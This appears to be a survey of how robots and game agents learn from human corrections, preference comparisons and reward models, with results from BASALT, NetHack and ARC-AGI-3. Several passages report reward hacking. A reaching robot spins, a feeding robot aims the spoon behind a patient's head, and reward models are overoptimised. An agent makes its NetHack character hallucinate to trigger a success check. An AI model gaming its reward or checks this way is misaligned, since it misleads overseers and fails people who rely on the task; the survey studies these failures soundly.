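| Method | Use of the human's corrections | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Clones them, with no task reward | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | Learns action values from them, with no task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |
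| HIL-SERL | Adds them to the data for reinforcement learning | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| PVP* | Adjusts action values to favour them | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| SILRI | Keeps the policy close to an imitation of them | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | Compares them with the rejected actions | 100% | 70% | 68% |

OHP-RL clearly leads only on the ball. Mo and colleagues also describe its lead on the sandbag as substantial, but it is only two percentage points ahead of SILRI there, and they don't state the number of trials. Corrections alone were not enough, since OHP-RL without the task reward pressed the bell in only 34% of trials.

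In a further test on the sandbag task, the operators switched from moving the arm towards the goal to moving it away from danger. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. A retreat is a poor action to imitate, but it still shows that the action the robot proposed was worse.

On humanoid robots, even human corrections can be poor examples. In *ROVE* (2026), operators who took over a humanoid's body and hands often hesitated or pulled back before they made progress. A policy trained with HG-DAgger copied the hesitation and did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone. ROVE instead learned which parts of the recordings led to progress and favoured those. Over three rounds of practice and correction, its success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

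The timing of a correction also affects what it teaches. Someone who takes the wheel just before the car hits a tree shows how to avoid the tree, but not how to stay on the road. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the effect on a simulated humanoid, with a trained policy in place of the human expert. HG-DAgger earned an average reward of 4,165 from prompt corrections and 3,343 from the same amount of late ones. On a simulated highway, real people supervised the car and rated on a four-point scale how late each of their interventions was. Zhu and colleagues used these ratings to learn which earlier actions had led to trouble. Their policy crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger.

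Repeated corrections can also show which features mattered to the person. *BEE* (2026) predicts how someone would correct a proposed movement and how much those corrections vary in each direction, then weights each direction by the inverse of that variance. If operators set the gripper's height to within about 1 mm but its sideways position only to within about 10 mm, height gets 100 times the weight. The robot can then look for a faster or more reliable movement in the directions where people were less particular. Its success rate averaged 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods with the same amount of practice.

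## What do preference comparisons teach, and what do they leave out?

A person must be able to operate a robot, at least briefly, to correct it. In a preference comparison, they only have to choose the better of two recordings. These choices are used to train a reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would judge behaviour, and the agent then learns from the model's scores by trial and error. Researchers call the whole procedure preference-based reinforcement learning.

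### From two clips to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) sets out a version of preference learning that much later work follows. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward predicted by a reward model. Meanwhile, the software cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's behaviour. A person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, and the policy trains on the updated model. The next clips show the agent's updated behaviour.

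The reward model gives a number to every step, and a clip's total R is the sum over its steps. The Bradley–Terry model, the two-option case of Jeon and colleagues' formula, turns the totals into a choice probability, here with β = 1:

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) ÷ (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Training minimises −log of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose the model predicts totals of 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, which gives A a 69% chance. If the person picks B, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17. Training then pushes B's total up and A's down, each in proportion to 0.69, the probability the model gave A. If one update moved each total by half of 0.69, A would fall to about 0.86 and B would rise to about 0.75, reducing A's chance to 53%. If the person had picked A instead, training would have pushed A's total up and B's down, but less than half as strongly, because the model gave B only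 a 31% chance.

People sometimes press the wrong key. If the model scores two clips ten points apart and the person picks the lower-scored one, the loss is about 10, and that one mistake can distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the loss from any one answer to about 3.

### Nine hundred answers for a backflip

With this method, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons that the researchers made in less than an hour. They also used 700 comparisons for each of eight standard simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari video games. Contractors made most of these, taking three to five seconds for each, after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task. On the robot tasks, training on the comparisons worked nearly as well as training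 on the real reward. Results on the games were more mixed.

People can recognise a backflip but not demonstrate one, since nobody can work the joints of a one-legged robot quickly enough. Researchers could write a reward for it by hand, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that this took them two hours and produced a less elegant flip than training from comparisons did. This is one behaviour, judged by the people who built the method, so it shows that comparisons can be quicker but not how often they are. The team also used about 1,300 comparisons to train a car in the racing game Enduro to stay level with other cars. Training on the game's own score, which rewards overtaking, would have taught it to pass them.

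Comparisons can only convey what the judge can see. In one test, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. Thick lines drawn in the scene solved that case by helping the judges see depth. Forces are harder to show, and a person watching a video of the itch-scratching robot might not notice how hard it was pressing.

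### Choosing what to ask

A comparison can provide at most one bit of information, and at most 0.47 bits if the robot can already predict the answer with 90% confidence. Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid questions with predictable answers by training several reward models and showing people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random. They call the method a crude approximation, since models can disagree about clips that have little to do with the task.

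A more selective method targets what earlier teaching missed. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop but pays little attention to how close the cup comes to people. The robot's software sorts the features of the task into those the demonstrations taught well, those they neglected and those that are irrelevant. It keeps its estimates of how much the well-taught features matter, discards those for the neglected features and sets those for the irrelevant features near zero. It then asks the question expected to provide the most information, which will usually be about a neglected feature. A standard method would start from the faulty estimates and use its first questions to correct them.

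In simulation, this raised the robot's reward by an average of 13% after five questions, compared with the standard method. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in one of the 20 configurations. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. When only one feature was neglected, these explanations helped at first but later did harm, because answers about one feature don't show how to weigh it against the rest.

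Twelve people then answered ten questions for each task and condition, and both the better questions and the explanations improved the result. Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so they did not test whether the software could find them. The participants rated comparisons as much less physically demanding than another group had rated guiding a robot arm by hand (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard questionnaire), but the difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

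### Letting people name what they are judging

Suppose one robot moves toast to a plate with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, and another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Someone choosing the better attempt must weigh hygiene against success, but their choice doesn't show how they weighed the two. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let annotators name their own axes of quality, such as speed or hygiene, and give a separate preference on each. Five judgments from one pair of videos can provide up to five bits of information, and each label took a little over half as long to collect as a single overall preference.

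The reward model takes the name of an axis as input and scores a whole recording on that axis. The policy then trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with their scores as part of its input. At run time, the operator requests high scores, much as operators of π0.7 can request quality 5.

The team tested the method on four tasks with a real robot arm:

| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
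|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation, with successful attempts added | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall preference, with extra comparisons | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform preferences | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The reported gain of 38 percentage points is the difference between the averages in the second and last rows. The extra comparisons roughly matched the number of freeform labels on three tasks, so a shortage of labels does not explain the poor results of overall preferences there. But Torne and colleagues designed the cube task, which asks for a particular one of three bowls, to test whether an operator can steer the policy. The other methods have no way to request a bowl, and their results are close to the one in three expected by chance. Without that task the gain is still large, at about 33 points, though each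 figure comes from only 20 attempts. Annotators chose their own axes only for the toast task. For the other three, the researchers fixed the axes beforehand, which puts some of the designer's knowledge back into the feedback.

The advantage was smaller on one of the two simulated tasks, which was to put two objects into the right containers in the right order. Policies trained with freeform preferences succeeded in 84% of attempts and those trained with overall preferences in 79%, a gap within the margin of error. When the team averaged the scores from the freeform reward model and used them only to weight the training data, success fell to 18%, so how the policy uses the scores matters at least as much as how people give them.

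On the other simulated task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the recordings showed fast placements only on the left. The freeform policy combined speed with the right-hand placement and took 253 steps on average, compared with about 392 for the policy trained on overall preferences. The freeform policy could also switch to the left peg on request, without retraining.

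### Different rewards, same answers

Even unlimited, error-free answers don't fully determine the reward. Suppose every clip lasts 25 steps. Adding 1 to the reward for each step raises both clips' totals by 25, which changes neither the difference between them nor the predicted choice. The added reward is harmless if every run has the same length. But if the agent can end a run early, an extra point per step gives it a reason to prolong the run, and a point less gives it a reason to end the run sooner.

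Comparisons also leave open which step in a clip earned the reward. A clip of two steps has the same total whether the steps earn 3 and 0 or 0 and 3. Comparisons involving clips that contain only one of the two steps can settle this, but people may never see such clips.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried two remedies on a simulated off-road robot, using 350 human comparisons. The first penalizes large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next while the reward model is being trained. The second asks people to tick reasons for their choice, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness", and trains the model to predict those reasons too. The robot trained on a hand-written task reward plus the learned reward, which was given either a low or a high weight.

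| Training of the reward model | Success, low weight | Success, high weight |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| With reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| With the penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| With both | 78.3% | 73.3% |

The penalty needs no extra work from people, and on its own it did better than the reasons at both weights. In a blind evaluation with three annotators, it also scored about as well as the two remedies together. Both remedies help choose among the rewards that fit people's answers, the penalty by adding an assumption and the reasons by asking a further question. The penalty makes the reward harder to learn when it really does change suddenly, such as when a cup tips over.

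### The spoon behind the head

A reward model can predict nearly every preference correctly and still have learned the wrong reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. A program used the true reward to answer every comparison correctly.

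| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In almost all the recordings, the spoon approached from the front. If d is the spoon's distance in cm in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it, the correct reward is −|d|. A reward of −d ranks any two positions in front of the mouth in the same order, but 10 cm behind the mouth it gives +10 instead of −10. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, because speed and reward were weakly correlated in the training clips and spinning produced far higher speeds than any in those clips.

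All three reward models scored the failed behaviour higher than the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward, so bad training of the policy was not the cause. The fault resembles the brake light on the dashboard, but a cloned policy stays fairly close to its data, whereas an agent that maximises a learned reward searches for situations where that reward is high.

The remedies helped unevenly. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching robot but not the feeding robot, whose problem came from an input it needs, the spoon's position. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger model was enough, but performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues gave the reward model a hand-written feature that recorded whether the robot had just made a proper scratching movement. Leaving out a relevant input can also hurt performance. When the feeding reward model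 could not observe the food, the robot brought an empty spoon to the patient's mouth, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A robot that likewise could not observe the food still succeeded 99% of the time when trained with the true reward.

### Too much optimisation

Powerful training can exploit errors in a reward model just as it exploits a faulty hand-written reward. Most measurements of this effect come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a fixed "gold" reward model stands in for human judges. A second model learns from its comparisons, and a policy then trains on the second model. The gold score follows a curve:

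R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from where it started, and α and β depend on the learned reward model and its data. With α = 3 and β = 1, the gold score peaks at d = 7.4 and falls back to zero at d = 20, while the learned model's score keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Language models often get high scores by writing long answers, but correcting for length did not remove the decline.

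The usual remedy is to limit the divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how large the limit should be. In their model, the gain Δ over the starting policy can be at most

Δ ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards among possible responses, K is the limit on the divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies only about σ√(2 log n) above the average. If p = 1 and K is large, the ceiling is 3.9σ for a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ for a million. Once K exceeds the logarithm, loosening it further cannot raise the ceiling and leaves more room to exploit the reward model's errors. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the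 predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

This result may not carry over to robots. When Tien and colleagues added a penalty on divergence, their robot did even worse, because a learned network estimated the divergence and the robot could exploit that network's errors too.

The evidence for collecting new comparisons throughout training is stronger in control tasks. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely. A judge shown new clips of that rally could have rated it lower. Collecting comparisons throughout training requires people to remain available, and it corrects only the faults they can see.

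### Starting from a hand-written reward

A designer who can write a rough reward need not throw it away. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, add a learned correction to it:

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a))

Here r₀ is the rough reward, such as a penalty for the distance between the robot's hand and an object, and r′ is a network trained on comparisons. The agent moves towards the object from the start, so people soon have sensible clips to compare. The correction can change the reward at each step by at most 1, and r₀ typically varies by about 1, so the correction may be too small to cancel an extreme error in r₀.

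On the tasks where Cao and colleagues trained on rough rewards alone, success never exceeded 60%, but with the correction it reached 100%. Combining rough rewards with the correction also required fewer comparisons. When they cut the number of comparisons per round from 50 to 5, a standard method fell below 60% success, while the combination stayed at 85% or more, whether a person or a language model had written the rough rewards. In a button-pressing task with 10% of the answers wrong, the combination succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 16% for a standard method. With 15% wrong, the figures were 46% and 2%.

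Cao and colleagues also reversed the sign of the rough reward, so that it favoured moving away from the goal, and the robot still learned the task. The network receives the rough reward r₀ as an input, so it can learn that low values go with preferred behaviour. On a real arm, after equal training in simulation, the combined method succeeded in 95% of attempts to pick up a block and carry it to a target, and the standard method in none. The gap was much smaller for pushing a block, where the combined method succeeded in 95% of attempts and the standard method in 90%.

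### When a program answers instead of people

Zhu and colleagues write that most robot research on human preferences uses an oracle, a program that picks the clip with the higher true reward, because people's time is expensive. They cite four example papers rather than a count, but the description fits Tien and colleagues' study and nearly all of Cao and colleagues' experiments. Such experiments can test whether a method recovers a reward that somebody has already written, but not the main attraction of comparisons, that a judge may react to something nobody wrote down.

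Using a program instead of people to answer the comparisons weakens the evidence for successes more than the evidence for failures. Tien and colleagues' robots failed after tens of thousands of perfect answers, so human error cannot be to blame. A claim that a method needs only 400 answers is less secure if a program gave them. Christiano and colleagues compared the two on their robot tasks and found that human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. On one task human answers worked better, because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright, which helped it learn.

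Zhu and colleagues also cite arguments that answers without noise can harm learning. An oracle reveals only which clip is better, whereas noisy answers can also show by how much, since a person who picks A 95% of the time must see a bigger difference than one who picks it 73% of the time. However, when Tien and colleagues tested this kind of noise, their robots did far worse, even though the reward models' predictions stayed as accurate as before.

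Some trials with people also rely on a written reward. Cao and colleagues had five volunteers answer 400 questions about opening a window, and the combined method learned faster than the standard one. But the screen showed each clip's total reward for reference. Merker and colleagues told their participants the four objectives and showed them three ideal movements, so the study measured how well people can convey a goal they have been given.

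Zhu and colleagues' own test with human answers gave less favourable results. On the simulated highway, a policy trained on 2,200 compared pairs, along with demonstrations and corrections, crashed or left the road in 83% of runs, only two percentage points fewer than HG-DAgger without the comparisons. At a roundabout, the rates were 32% with the comparisons and 36% for HG-DAgger without them. However, the researchers collected the comparisons as one fixed set instead of gathering more as the policy changed.

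## Which channel has worked better in games?

Game contests make it easier to compare hand-engineered structure with learned feedback, because many teams attempt the same task under the same rules. The 2021 BASALT contest set four tasks in Minecraft: finding a cave, making and photographing a waterfall, penning two animals, and building a house in the style of a village. Teams could use any method. Contractors compared the finished agents thousands of times, and the organisers turned their preferences into scores, with 0 as the average for each task. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a close finish among the top three.

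| Team | Method | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | Engineered steps with learned parts | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 |
| Obsidian | Imitation | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| NotYourRL | Imitation, after an attempt at preference learning | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Organisers' baseline | Behaviour cloning | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 |

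KAIROS, the team of Goecks and colleagues, won because of its score on the waterfall task. Over the other three tasks it averaged −0.05, compared with 0.74 for Obsidian and 0.69 for NotYourRL. The waterfall task suits a script because, once the agent is up a mountain, it only has to empty a bucket, step back and turn round. The judging was also noisy. According to Milani and colleagues, about 80% of the 2021 comparisons were draws, and Shah and colleagues think a second round of judging might well have reordered the top three.

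Obsidian used a form of inverse reinforcement learning that learns a value for each action from the demonstrations and from the agent's own practice. Its network had a memory, which made a large difference on the waterfall task because the agent could learn to stay near the water it had just poured and end the run there instead of wandering off.

The team NotYourRL planned to learn from preference comparisons but ran out of time to collect human answers. Instead, it used a program that labelled the clips by three rules: a human's clip was preferred to the agent's, the agent's to one of random play, and a later clip to an earlier one. These labels depended only on who had produced a clip and when, not on details such as whether a pen had a gate. The reward model predicted over 80% of them correctly, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, so the team dropped it and entered a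 policy trained only by imitation. None of the top teams used live human feedback, so the 2021 results compare structure with imitation but provide almost no evidence about preference comparisons.

### How much the structure contributed

KAIROS had hand-written step sequences for all four tasks, like the six steps for the pen. Many of the moves between steps were triggered by a classifier trained on 81,888 images that people had labelled. It gave each picture one or more of 13 labels, such as "inside a cave" or "facing a wall". The software could not read the agent's position from the game, so it estimated the position from the agent's key presses. Walking covers 4.317 metres a second, and the software could not reliably tell when the agent was stuck, so five seconds of walking into a wall would shift the estimate by almost 22 metres.

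Goecks and colleagues tested how much each part contributed by showing pairs of videos to seven people, who made 268 judgments. The ratings below are based on which agent they thought did the task best.

| Task | Cloned | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| Waterfall | 15.2 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| Pen | 21.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 33.9 |
| House | 19.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
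| All tasks | 20.3 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 32.6 |

The "engineered" agent differed from the hybrid only in that it explored by random movements instead of using the navigation policy learned from demonstrations. It kept the learned classifier. The 1.3-point gap between the two agents therefore measures what learned navigation added, and it is smaller than the uncertainty in either rating. The engineered agent did better on the house task, but that margin could also be chance. Each of the six possible pairings had only about 11 judgments on each of the four tasks.

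The hybrid's lead of 5.2 points over pure cloning is more secure. It reflects the steps, the scripts and the classifier together, and it almost disappears on the cave task, which is mostly walking around. The judges also found the hybrid more human-like than the agent that learned only from humans (26.9 against 20.1). Goecks and colleagues attribute this to a hand-written rule for getting out of water, where the cloned agent tended to get stuck.

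### A better starting point in 2022

For the second contest, OpenAI supplied over 600 hours of new demonstrations and VPT, a network that had already learned to move around in Minecraft from online videos. All the agents could now explore, and they differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently.

| Entry | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GoUp | Engineered steps and scripts, with learned movement and vision | 0.73 |
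| UniTeam | Copies actions from the most similar recorded moment | 0.13 |
| voggite | Cloning with extra weight on rare actions, and some hand-written triggers | 0.06 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and preference comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation, then a reward model from preferences | −0.38 |
| Organisers' baseline | Behaviour cloning from VPT | −0.32 |
| Two expert players | | 2.43 and 2.17 |
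| Random actions | | −1.35 |

GoUp won with the same kind of design that KAIROS had used the year before. It labelled less than a third as many images, but its animal detector could tell species apart, so the agent could apply a rule about matching animals. Its code also checked the output of the learned parts. When a classifier labelled the ground as flat, the agent made a few test movements, compared the pictures before and after, and dug or filled in blocks if the ground was uneven. If that failed, it looked for another site.

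GoUp came first on every task except finding a cave, where UniTeam's copying did better. GoUp beat the other entries by a large margin but fell far short of humans. On the pen task, it scored 0.28, while the two human players scored about 2.5.

KAIROS dropped its state machine to follow the contest's aim of learning from feedback. Its new agent finished slightly below the cloning baseline, but one of the contest's advisers gave it a research prize.

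This is weak evidence against preference comparisons, because the agents got so little training and feedback. To check the finalists, the organisers retrained their agents for at most four days on one Tesla K80, a graphics processor from 2014, with up to ten hours of human feedback. Split evenly among the four tasks, that is one day of training and two and a half hours of feedback each. At the speed of the contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a person would give 1,800 to 3,000 answers in that time, well short of the 5,500 used there for each Atari game. Judging whether an agent has closed a pen also requires longer clips than those experiments used.

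A script needs no training. The contest also limited computation and feedback during retraining, but not the time that programmers spent on their scripts over its four months. Such rules favor a team that writes its knowledge down over one whose agent must discover the same thing by trial and error.

### Hand-written bots in NetHack

NetHack, first released in 1987, is a dungeon game drawn in text characters. To win, a player must descend more than 50 randomly generated levels, find an amulet and bring it back up. Death is permanent, and a winning game can last hundreds of thousands of steps. The 2021 NetHack Challenge invited teams to either train an agent or write one by hand, and drew 631 submissions.

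*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that hand-written bots took the top three places in the contest. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry in the track for neural networks. RAPH was a hybrid in which hand-written rules determined when to eat, explore or fight, and a trained network controlled only the fighting.

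AutoAscend consists of strategies that interrupt one another. Combat interrupts exploration when a monster appears, and emergency healing interrupts combat. Many of its rules are the kind players write in guides. For example, it eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full, falls back on rations when hungry, and prays when it faints from hunger, but never within 500 turns of its last prayer. An agent that learns from the score has to discover each of these rules through games in which it starves, and it is hard to learn that a skipped meal led to a death thousands of steps later.

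Limited computation is a less convincing explanation for the learned systems' results here than in BASALT. Kakao Brain's team, which came second in the neural track, used 16 graphics processors and trained separate policies for the harder starting characters, each for 10 billion game steps. It still finished well behind the hand-written bots.

Nobody came close to winning the game, so the median score decided the ranking. Many teams optimized for that score, with some agents staying on the top levels, away from dangerous monsters, and others stopping once they had enough points. In these cases the human designers themselves exploited a faulty measure, both in hand-written code and through training. Staying near the surface probably also contributed to the many deaths by starvation, since food runs out there.

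In *LuckyMera*, Quarantiello, Marzeddu and colleagues (2023) later built another bot from skills they ranked by priority by hand, and its scores would have placed it among the top six. They trained their neural skills only in small practice rooms because they considered the full game too hard for reinforcement learning at the time.

### Copying the winner

A network could in principle learn to play well by copying AutoAscend. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) recorded about 110,000 of the bot's games, or 3.2 billion steps, and noted which of its 11 strategies produced each action. They then trained networks on the recordings, some with a hierarchy that mirrored the bot's. In the hierarchical networks, one part predicts the current strategy, and a separate part for each strategy picks the action.

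| Policy | Mean score, cloning | Mean score, cloning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 658 | 1,204 |
| Recurrent network with hierarchy | 931 | 1,551 |
| Recurrent network and transformer | 1,318 | 1,326 |
| Recurrent network and transformer with hierarchy | 1,151 | 1,346 |

AutoAscend itself averaged 8,556 in the same test. The hierarchy raised the cloned recurrent network's score by about 40%, while enlarging that network's output layers without a hierarchy did not help. The hierarchy lowered the score of a cloned transformer, the type of network behind language models. Piterbarg and colleagues suggest that the hierarchy helps networks that fit the recordings too loosely and hurts those that fit them too closely.

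More data did little to close the gap. As the number of recorded games rose from 10 to 100,000, the scores levelled off at around 1,000, and doubling the size of the transformer model made it worse. Piterbarg and colleagues conclude that scale alone is not enough. However, they trained every policy for 48 hours on a single graphics processor, so the finding may not hold for a much larger budget. The recordings also showed the text screen but not the records that the AutoAscend bot kept of the levels it had left and the contents of its bag. A policy trained to copy the bot has to reconstruct this information from thousands of earlier screens.

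A reward model can take the place of recordings. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes Motif, a method that used a language model's judgments of progress in NetHack to train a reward, then trained an agent on that reward. One task was to reach the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. The agent made its own character hallucinate, so that something next to it appeared on the screen as the Oracle, and the game's success check counted the task as complete. The learned reward had encouraged the agent to explore widely enough to find this trick, but the fault was in the hand-written check.

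### What large budgets changed

In StarCraft II and Dota 2, learning agents used far more computation. DeepMind's AlphaStar started by imitating human players in 971,000 recorded games of StarCraft II, which placed it above 84% of ranked players. It then played against other versions of itself for 44 days, with 32 of Google's AI chips for each agent in training. In 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of players.

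OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without demonstrations, using a shaped reward with hand-written terms for things like gold, experience and kills. It trained for ten months and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. People still supplied some structure by scripting item purchases and limiting the match to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

These two agents show that demonstrations or a shaped reward can produce play at the highest level without a hand-written strategy, but they don't show that the same budget would have been enough in NetHack. In a two-sided game, an agent that plays itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, so it meets harder problems only as it improves. NetHack has no such opponent, and its early levels can kill a beginner within minutes.

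### Language models with hand-written skills

Language models are trained on game guides, so people no longer have to write all of that knowledge into a bot. They usually still build a harness, which is software that describes the game to the model, stores information for it and carries out its commands. Some parts of a harness contain knowledge about one game, and others would be useful in any game. *GlyphBench* (2026) describes a harness with both kinds of parts for Craftax, a survival game with elements of Minecraft and NetHack. It gives the model an extended guide to the game and advice for the current floor, along with a general-purpose scratchpad and landmark database.

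Many well-known results come from a single model with a single harness, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the game Pokémon Blue in May 2025 after about 800 hours. Its harness read map data from the game's memory and included helper agents for finding paths. The developer kept changing the harness during the run. A second run with a fixed harness took about half as long.

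*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison in NetHack. Fourteen language models played with basic commands, with 78 hand-written skills such as "explore" and "fight", or with both. The progress score is a percentage based on the deepest level and the experience a player has reached, converted using records of human games.

| Average of 14 models | Basic commands | Both | Skills only |
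|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

The skills nearly tripled progress, though it remained tiny in every version. They also cut the cost by 86%, since the model makes one decision where it would otherwise make several. GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, reached the fourth level in 84% of games with skills and 3% without. All three versions also had human-made software that remembered the map and tracked the inventory, so the comparison doesn't measure what that software contributed.

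The skills have gaps, as the macros for robot arms did in CaP-X. In one game, a guard would let the agent out of a vault only if it dropped its gold, which no skill covered. After several useless calls, the agent used basic commands to drop the gold and follow the guard's corridor, then went back to the "explore" skill. When Cupiał and colleagues removed whole families of skills, the agents that also had basic commands generally lost less. Keeping those commands available more than doubled the cost per game, but it let agents work around mistakes and omissions in the library.

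### Training on top of the skills

Cupiał and colleagues also trained two small models by reinforcement learning, using the change in the game's score as the reward. The progress of one of them, Qwen-3.5-4B, changed as follows.

| Actions available | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Basic commands | 0.29% | 1.94% |
| Both | 0.94% | 3.64% |
| Skills only | 1.49% | 4.36% |
| Skills only, after imitating a larger model | 3.41% | 5.25% |

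Training made up for some of the missing structure. The trained model with basic commands made more progress than the untrained model with skills (1.94% against 1.49%), although it reached an average depth of only 1.5 levels, against 2.5. But the model with skills gained more from training, so the gap between skills and basic commands widened. The best result came from combining hand-written skills, demonstrations from a larger model and a reward.

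The models trained for the same number of decisions and updates, but not the same number of game steps. One call to a skill can cover many steps, so the models with skills trained on more of the game. This is a benefit of structure, but it left the models with basic commands less experience to learn from. The models with skills also improved faster per hour of training.

### General tools instead of game knowledge

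Stronger models have since gone much further in NetHack with a harness that contains almost no knowledge of the game. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents one addition, a file that records every observation, action and outcome and that the agent can search with its own programs. Each agent played five games in a row in the same dungeon and kept the file from one game to the next.

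| Model | Best progress in five games, without the file | With the file |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 13.5% | 24.5% |
| Kimi | 5.1% | 11.3% |

These are averages over 10 to 15 sets of five games. The best single game reached 40.8%, compared with 20.6% for the best game on the public leaderboard, which GPT-6 Astra played with no tools and a short memory. Glyphbox, a harness written for NetHack with functions for pathfinding and exploration, reached 12.6% with the older GPT-5.2. Because the models differ, these figures don't show whether a general log is better than game-specific functions. They do show that an agent can now get further without such functions than earlier agents got with them. The percentage estimates how likely a human at that point would be to go on and win, so even the best game was far from a win.

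ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of what a harness contributes, because nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal of its games. Each is a puzzle on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the agent has to work out by experiment what its actions do. The score for a level is

S = min((h ÷ a)², 1.15)

where h is the number of actions a fairly typical human needs and a is the number the agent takes. An agent that needs 40 actions where the human needs 20 scores 25%. Later levels count for more.

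GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness, which lets a model keep notes, according to ARC Prize's September 2026 post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. In December, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, again with a special adapter from the provider. With the right software, current models can solve these games about as efficiently as people do. The 37-point gap in September came from the software around the model, but the two totals aren't enough to identify which part of the software mattered.

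Fox and colleagues' tests on the 25 public games are more informative because they changed one part at a time. With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 actions per game, a plain coding agent scored 24.0%, and adding the log raised this to 41.2%. WorldModeler, a specialised harness, scored 45.1% but used 5.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). Its prompt is about 600 lines long and includes instructions to write a simulator of each game and keep it up to date. The log's prompt is about 30 lines long and has no instruction to write a simulator, but the agent sometimes wrote one anyway. In a maze game where it did so, it scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without the log averaged 34.2%.

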